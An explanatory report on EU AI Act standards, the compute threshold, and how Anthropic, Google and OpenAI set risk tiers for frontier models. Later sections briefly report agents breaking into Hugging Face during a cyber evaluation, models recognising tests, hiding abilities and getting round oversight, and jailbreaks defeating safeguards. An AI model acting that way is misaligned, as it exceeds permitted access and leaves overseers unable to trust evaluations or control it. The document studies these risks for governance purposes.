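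These dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if some standards are still missing. The Commission can fill a gap by adopting its own "common specifications", technical rules that also give a presumption of conformity.

The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). That was nearly three and a half years after the first request. A week later, European Parliament Research reported that the other standards were still in development.

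The schedule for the risk management draft shows why the late 2026 target was hard to meet. JTC 21 finished the text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry. Swedish readers could comment from 11 May to 1 July 2026. German readers also received a translation, and their enquiry ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Even without a formal vote, that left only a few weeks to publish the standard by the end of the year, and the Commission must still review the text before citing it.

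A provider that has sold at least one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption for older systems spares companies from redesigning products that already work, but it rewards those that launch early and then avoid improvements, as the transition for medical software does.

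The Commission has also proposed faster procedures for all European standards. Its October 2026 plan would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, partly through clearer deadlines and interim documents, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). By that measure the AI standards are not especially slow, but their original timetable allowed less than two years.

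### An insulin calculator under two laws

Suppose the phone app that calculates insulin doses now uses a model trained on patients' records. Rule 11 of the medical device regulation puts the app in class III, so a notified body must assess it before sale.

That assessment also makes the app high-risk under the AI Act, because the app is itself a product under one of the laws in Annex I. An app in class IIa would also be high-risk and face the same requirements. Software in class I is normally not high-risk, because it needs no notified body.

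The notified body that checks the app under the medical rules also checks it against the AI Act, so the manufacturer does not need two separate assessments. The manufacturer can also combine its procedures for both laws in one quality management system. Notified bodies for medical devices may do this work if authorities have already checked that they meet certain requirements of the AI Act, such as independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

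The AI Act mainly adds work on data, logging, human oversight and fundamental rights. The manufacturer might set a criterion of at most one dangerously wrong dose in 10,000. Suppose that pregnant users receive 5 percent of the doses and that the training data included few of them. The model is dangerously wrong once in 1,000 doses for them and once in 20,000 for everyone else. The overall rate is

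0.05 × 1/1,000 + 0.95 × 1/20,000 = 0.0000975

which is just under one in 10,000. The app passes, although pregnant users face 20 times the risk of other users. A separate criterion for each group would reveal the problem. A careful manufacturer would set one under the medical rules as well, but the AI Act makes it harder to justify leaving it out.

The high-risk rules will apply to new apps from August 2028. An app already on sale by then is exempt until its manufacturer significantly changes the design, which may happen when the manufacturer prepares it for class III.

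Because the two laws are linked, a change to a medical class can also change which software the AI Act treats as high-risk. The Commission's proposal of December 2025 would put some medical software in lower classes. Any software that moved to class I and no longer needed a notified body would also leave the high-risk class, without an amendment to the AI Act. A trial of the new Rule 11 should therefore record each app's medical class and whether it is high-risk under the AI Act.

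Lawmakers want to reduce the overlap further. By August 2027 the Commission must identify AI Act requirements that it can limit because a product law already gives equal or better protection. It must also publish guidance on combining the two sets of rules and ask the standards bodies for documents that help companies comply with both at once.

### Machines on a separate track

Lawmakers went further for machinery in the 2026 amendment, moving it from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. Products in Section A, including medical devices, must meet the Act's requirements directly. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, which are governed by their own product laws instead. Lawmakers cited the overlap between the Act and machinery law, and the specific nature of the sector.

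A saw might use a camera with AI to stop the blade when a hand comes too close. If that AI meets the high-risk definition, the manufacturer will follow the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements to that regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, the manufacturer can gain a presumption of conformity by using JTC 21's standards, once the Commission has cited them.

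The saw's stopping function will still need a SIL or a performance level, but JTC 21's requirements for the trained network have no matching grades. A camera that needs performance level c and one that needs the stricter level e would therefore have to meet the same AI requirements, unless the Commission or the machinery committees decide how much more testing the level e camera's network needs.

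## Setting risk tiers for frontier AI models

The AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk largely by their use, such as ranking job applicants. Classifying by use does not work for a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, because the same model can write a cover letter, repair a program or explain how a virus spreads. Lawmakers and AI companies therefore grade the model itself, either by how much computation its training took or by the dangerous things it can do.

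### The compute threshold

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Systemic risk means, roughly, that the model could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security or society across the EU. The developer must test the model for such risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers of other general-purpose models mainly have to document their models and respect copyright.

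Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb: six operations for each parameter (a number that the model learns) and each token (a word or part of one) in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

which is just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens the total would be 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over it.

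The rule is easy to apply because a developer can make this calculation before training starts. But the amount of computing is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, pointed out that abilities are harder to predict for specialised biology models and for models that use extra computing on each answer. To allow for mistakes, the Act lets the Commission add a smaller model to the class or change the threshold, and lets a developer argue that a larger model poses no systemic risk.

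### Tiers under the Code of Practice

The further grades above the threshold come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, not from the Act. Independent experts wrote the Code for the Commission, and it appeared in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

Signatories must set tiers for at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. They must define each tier by measurable model capabilities, and they may add risk estimates. At least one tier must lie beyond the current model's capabilities, so that signatories plan their response in advance. They must also explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and they must include a safety margin.

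The Code leaves each company to set the number of tiers, the cut points and the safeguards for each tier, so one company's second tier may have little in common with another's. IEC 61508 also left others to decide which hazards belong at which level, but its four levels and their requirements were the same for everyone.

OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's frontier AI law. Anthropic also covers legal requirements in separate documents. An outsider may therefore have to read two sets of rules to learn how either company grades a model.

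### The companies' own frameworks

AI companies were setting risk tiers before the Code existed. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. More than a dozen companies had frameworks by June 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

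The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, with Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Danger | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google, April 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | One tracked level, one critical | High and Critical |
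| Cyber attacks | No separate threshold | One critical level | High and Critical |
| Manipulation | No separate threshold | One critical level, exploratory | None since 2025 |
| AI that speeds up AI research | One threshold | Two critical levels | High and Critical |
| AI that acts against human wishes | One threshold | One tracked level | Under study |

Most of these are capability thresholds, which are abilities that trigger stronger safeguards. A model reaches Anthropic's lower weapons threshold if it can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher threshold if it can replace the world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Neither definition includes a frequency.

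OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model rated High, and also during development for one rated Critical. For each critical level, Google recommends a level of security against theft from a scale by the research organisation RAND. It recommends level 4 for a model that could do all the work of any Google team improving AI, but only if the whole industry adopts that level too. For weapons and cyber attacks it recommends "2+", which it introduced in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government.

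### Levels borrowed from biology laboratories

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) found that companies rarely explain how they chose their thresholds. Anthropic, one of the most explicit, loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Biosafety level 1 covers organisms that do not make healthy adults ill, and level 4 covers viruses such as Ebola. Each level has its own rules for equipment such as air filters and protective suits, and nobody has to calculate the probability of an escape before applying them.

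Using biosafety levels as a model suited a field with no data on failure rates, but the comparison has limits. US health agencies publish recommended levels for many organisms, whereas Anthropic grades its own models. AI companies also sell access to their models, while laboratories keep their organisms contained.

Anthropic gradually moved away from the levels. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next level by the time it had developed models at the current one, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". In February 2026 it stopped using the levels to define safeguards for future models, since a fixed list of controls had proved "overly rigid". A developer should now make a strong argument that its model is safe, and the policy describes what that argument must cover. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that companies may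 disagree about what counts as a good argument.

The same revision changed what happens when safeguards are not ready. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It now promises to delay its most capable models only when it has a clear lead or when all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it does not yet match, though it may pause in other cases. Anthropic's reason was that if one company stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

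Anthropic justified this reduction by citing competition and did not claim that the models had become less dangerous. It therefore decided how much risk to accept and openly acknowledged doing so.

An earlier change, which Anthropic made on 14 May 2025, is harder to judge. The company excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model at that level. It argued that the danger from weapons came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and much less from a few employees who might steal the model. The argument is plausible, but given the timing, outsiders have reason to ask for the analysis behind it.

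### Disagreement over the number of grades

OpenAI's first framework had four levels, from Low to Critical. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the lower two because they had not triggered safeguards. A year later, Google added "tracked" levels below some of its critical levels, for risks that are significant but not severe.

The companies also disagree about whether to track manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in 2025, saying it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's own earlier Critical level had described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. Google added a manipulation level in September 2025, and the Code of Practice requires signatories to cover the subject. A company's choice of risks determines what its framework covers, much as a scope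 clause does for a standard.

Some thresholds are also hard to define. Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be met if AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress. Suppose that more computing and better methods together normally improve models by a factor of 9 a year. Doubling the pace fits two years of progress into one, so the factor becomes 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July version does not count cases where AI keeps progress steady that would otherwise have slowed sharply, so a model could do much of the research without reaching this part of the threshold.

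### The first model at OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI first used its highest risk level, Critical, in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It confirmed the level on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

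The August announcement shows a cautious way to handle a borderline case. Anthropic had done something similar with Claude Opus 4, applying ASL-3 safeguards before establishing that the model needed them. In the car industry, by contrast, engineers have a strong reason to argue for the lower ASIL when a case is borderline.

Between the two announcements, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The company's new monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing costs. A breach is a good reason to revise the rules, and the revision may well make them stricter. But OpenAI could rewrite its own scheme while a model was approaching the top level, which a carmaker cannot do with ISO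 26262 when one of its brakes turns out to need ASIL D.

### Capability thresholds or expected harm

Caputo and colleagues would define tiers by expected harm, which is likelihood times severity. For example, two models might both be able to guide a novice through making a toxin, but one is available only to vetted laboratories while anyone can download the other. A capability threshold puts them in the same tier, although the downloadable model is much more dangerous. Tiers based on expected harm separate them, and also show how much a safeguard reduces the risk. A company could then choose the cheapest combination of safeguards that reduces the risk to an acceptable level.

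Risk tiers with numerical limits would bring frontier AI closer to older industries such as nuclear power. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites British nuclear regulators, who treat an annual risk of death above 10⁻⁴ as unacceptable and one below 10⁻⁶ as broadly acceptable. AI companies already put numbers on severity. OpenAI, for example, calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. But the companies' frameworks don't set a tolerable frequency for such harms.

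Capability thresholds are practical because testers can measure an ability before anyone has misused it, and a company can prepare safeguards in advance. The Frontier Model Forum explains that nuclear engineers often take their probabilities from records of component failures, while the few numbers for frontier AI mostly come from expert opinion. Companies consider harm later, once a model crosses a capability threshold, when they judge whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. They usually express this judgment in words rather than numbers.

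The unsigned review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI for not stating how sure it must be that its safeguards work. A SIL, by comparison, includes a failure limit.

In 2025, the French non-profit SaferAI proposed a way to combine the approaches, drawing on nuclear power and aviation. As in calibrating a risk graph, a company would first state how much risk is tolerable, then translate that limit into pairs of measurable thresholds. Each pair would have one threshold for signs of danger, such as a score on a virology test, and one for safeguards, such as the share of attacks they block. If a model crosses the danger threshold, the safeguards must reach theirs.

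### A worked example

Suppose that groups around the world make 20 serious attempts a year to cause a biological disaster, and that each has a one in 10,000 chance of success. These numbers are invented. Without AI, the expected frequency is

20 × 10⁻⁴ = 2 × 10⁻³ disasters per year

or one in 500 years. A model that doubles the chance of success adds another 2 × 10⁻³. If society tolerates an addition of 10⁻⁴, the safeguards may let through only 10⁻⁴ ÷ (2 × 10⁻³) = 5 percent of the added risk, so they must stop 95 percent. If the model multiplies the chance by ten, it adds 1.8 × 10⁻², and the safeguards must stop about 99.4 percent.

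The answer also depends on the chance of success without AI:

| Chance per attempt without AI | Model doubles the chance | Model multiplies it by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Stop 50% | Stop 94.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Stop 95% | Stop 99.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Stop 99.5% | Stop 99.94% |

Researchers can partly measure how much a model helps novices make a weapon. They can give one group the model and another only internet search, then compare how far each gets with harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon. Such a trial does not show whether anyone could complete a whole attack.

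Testers can also estimate what share of attempts the safeguards stop. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.56 percent get through, they need about 540 independent attempts without a success. But real attempts are not independent, because any attacker can copy a published jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards).

Intelligence agencies have some information about the number of attempts, and Caputo and colleagues suggest that governments are better placed than AI companies to study malicious groups. The model may also increase the number by encouraging more people to try. If attempts rise from 20 to 40 and the chance of success doubles, the added risk is 6 × 10⁻³ and the safeguards must stop 98.3 percent.

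The estimate of the chance of success without AI has the weakest evidence, because few groups have ever tried. How much added risk to tolerate is a value judgement that evidence cannot settle. Caputo and colleagues argue that the public and governments should make that judgement, since companies under competitive pressure may cut corners.

These inputs are too uncertain to set a model's tier from the sum alone. But using a capability threshold does not avoid the problem, because a company that calls its safeguards sufficient has implicitly made the same guesses. If the company writes them down, others can challenge them. It could also run the sum with cautious inputs to check whether its safeguards would still be strong enough.

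Caputo and colleagues accept that numerical tiers will not work for every risk. They consider cyber attacks the most promising case for them, because organisations already report incidents and small attacks will probably come before large ones. For risks with very wide margins of error, they would define tiers by scenarios, with partial signs of a harmful scenario in the lower tiers and the full scenario in the highest. They would use capability thresholds only if scenarios also fail. They also want a safety buffer below each cut point, with wider buffers for higher tiers.

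Loss of control is especially hard to include in the sum, because a model that has not yet attempted to escape control provides no attempts to count. Anthropic argues the point in words, as the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026) shows. For example, it rates severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour as "very unlikely" and the expected harm from known misalignment as "low".

### A fixed or a moving baseline

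The example measures added risk against a world without AI. Companies often use a later baseline and ask what a new model adds to the tools people already have. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly capable model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that relaxing them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Google also considers other public models when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

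The approach has some logic. In the example, if one company's safeguards stop 99 percent of the added risk and a competitor's safeguards on an equally capable model stop only half, attackers will use the competitor's model. That adds 10⁻³ disasters a year, ten times the tolerable amount, however careful the first company is.

Measuring each model's added risk against the level just before its release can cause what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". If five successive models each add 10⁻⁴, each one passes, but together they add 5 × 10⁻⁴. With a fixed baseline, only the first would pass. The Forum's main objection to a fixed baseline is that a company that kept to it could fall behind less careful rivals.

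Ziosi and colleagues compare this reasoning to GAMAB, the French rail principle. The rail rule is stricter because it does not allow even a small increase in risk at each step.

### Formal standards for frontier models

Most formal standards for AI risk predate frontier models or do not deal with them specifically. Ziosi and colleagues say ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 are mainly for narrow AI, which does one kind of task. JTC 21's current drafts are for high-risk systems. The Act lets companies rely on the Code of Practice for general-purpose models until a harmonised standard exists.

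National bodies have also published guidance. In 2024, NIST, the US standards institute, issued a generative AI profile that lists risks and suggests actions for each, but does not sort models into tiers. China's internet regulator published an AI safety framework in 2025.

The Oxford memo of October 2025 compared five company frameworks with international standards and found gaps on both sides. The companies often did not state how they defined risk or explain how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. It was also unclear whether levels with similar numbers represented equal risk across different dangers, such as weapons and AI research, whereas two SIL 3 functions of the same kind share a failure limit.

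The standards lacked several useful ideas from the companies. General risk standards rarely include a quick check that triggers a deeper one, or product testing by outsiders. Some companies also give a model extra tools during testing, because users will do the same after release.

The February 2026 paper states such gaps as questions and names who should answer them. For example, it asks standards developers and assessment bodies how to design classes that companies cannot avoid through clever definitions. It asks regulators and developers where responsibility ends when another company adapts a model and builds it into a product.

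### Where the engineering precedents stop working

Aviation and railway engineers could draw on long service records, but frontier models have no comparable history. Companies replace them within months, and a good record for one model is weak evidence about the next. The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is not enough evidence to claim a very low failure rate.

Older schemes also deal mainly with accidents, while much of the concern about frontier AI is over deliberate misuse. The closest precedent is car cybersecurity, where engineers must keep reassessing the risk after a car goes on sale. Released AI models need the same reassessment. Caputo and colleagues would regrade a model after a new jailbreak, the appearance of a skilled terrorist group or an advance in the tools that users can attach to it. A company can add safeguards to a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall one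 that people have downloaded.

Standards committees revise their texts over years, but Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision lets a company correct a bad threshold quickly but gives outsiders little time to examine each change. Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Competitors, customers and national bodies have no vote, unlike in a standards committee. Anthropic publishes a record of its changes and plans to have outside experts review its risk reports.

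Few companies develop frontier AI models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, compared 12 companies' policies and found that eight included conditions for halting development plans. With so few companies, a regulator could examine each one closely, which FDA could never do with medical devices. But a few companies with similar interests are less likely to check one another in a committee. OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds that would apply to all leading developers, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. The proposal leaves the exact cut points open.

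A model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use, which is the most unusual difficulty in setting its tier. Littlewood and Strigini's formula applies only if the test resembles real operation. If a model can tell the difference, passing a thousand tests may be little evidence of how it will behave after release. A model could also hide an ability and so be placed in too low a tier. Anthropic's risk report lists awareness of testing among its limitations, and Google's tracked level for misalignment covers models that understand their situation well enough to get round basic oversight.

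In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars had detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. European regulators responded by adding tests on the road. AI companies can likewise monitor models in real use. The comparison is only partial, because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deception into the software, where investigators could find it, while a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.
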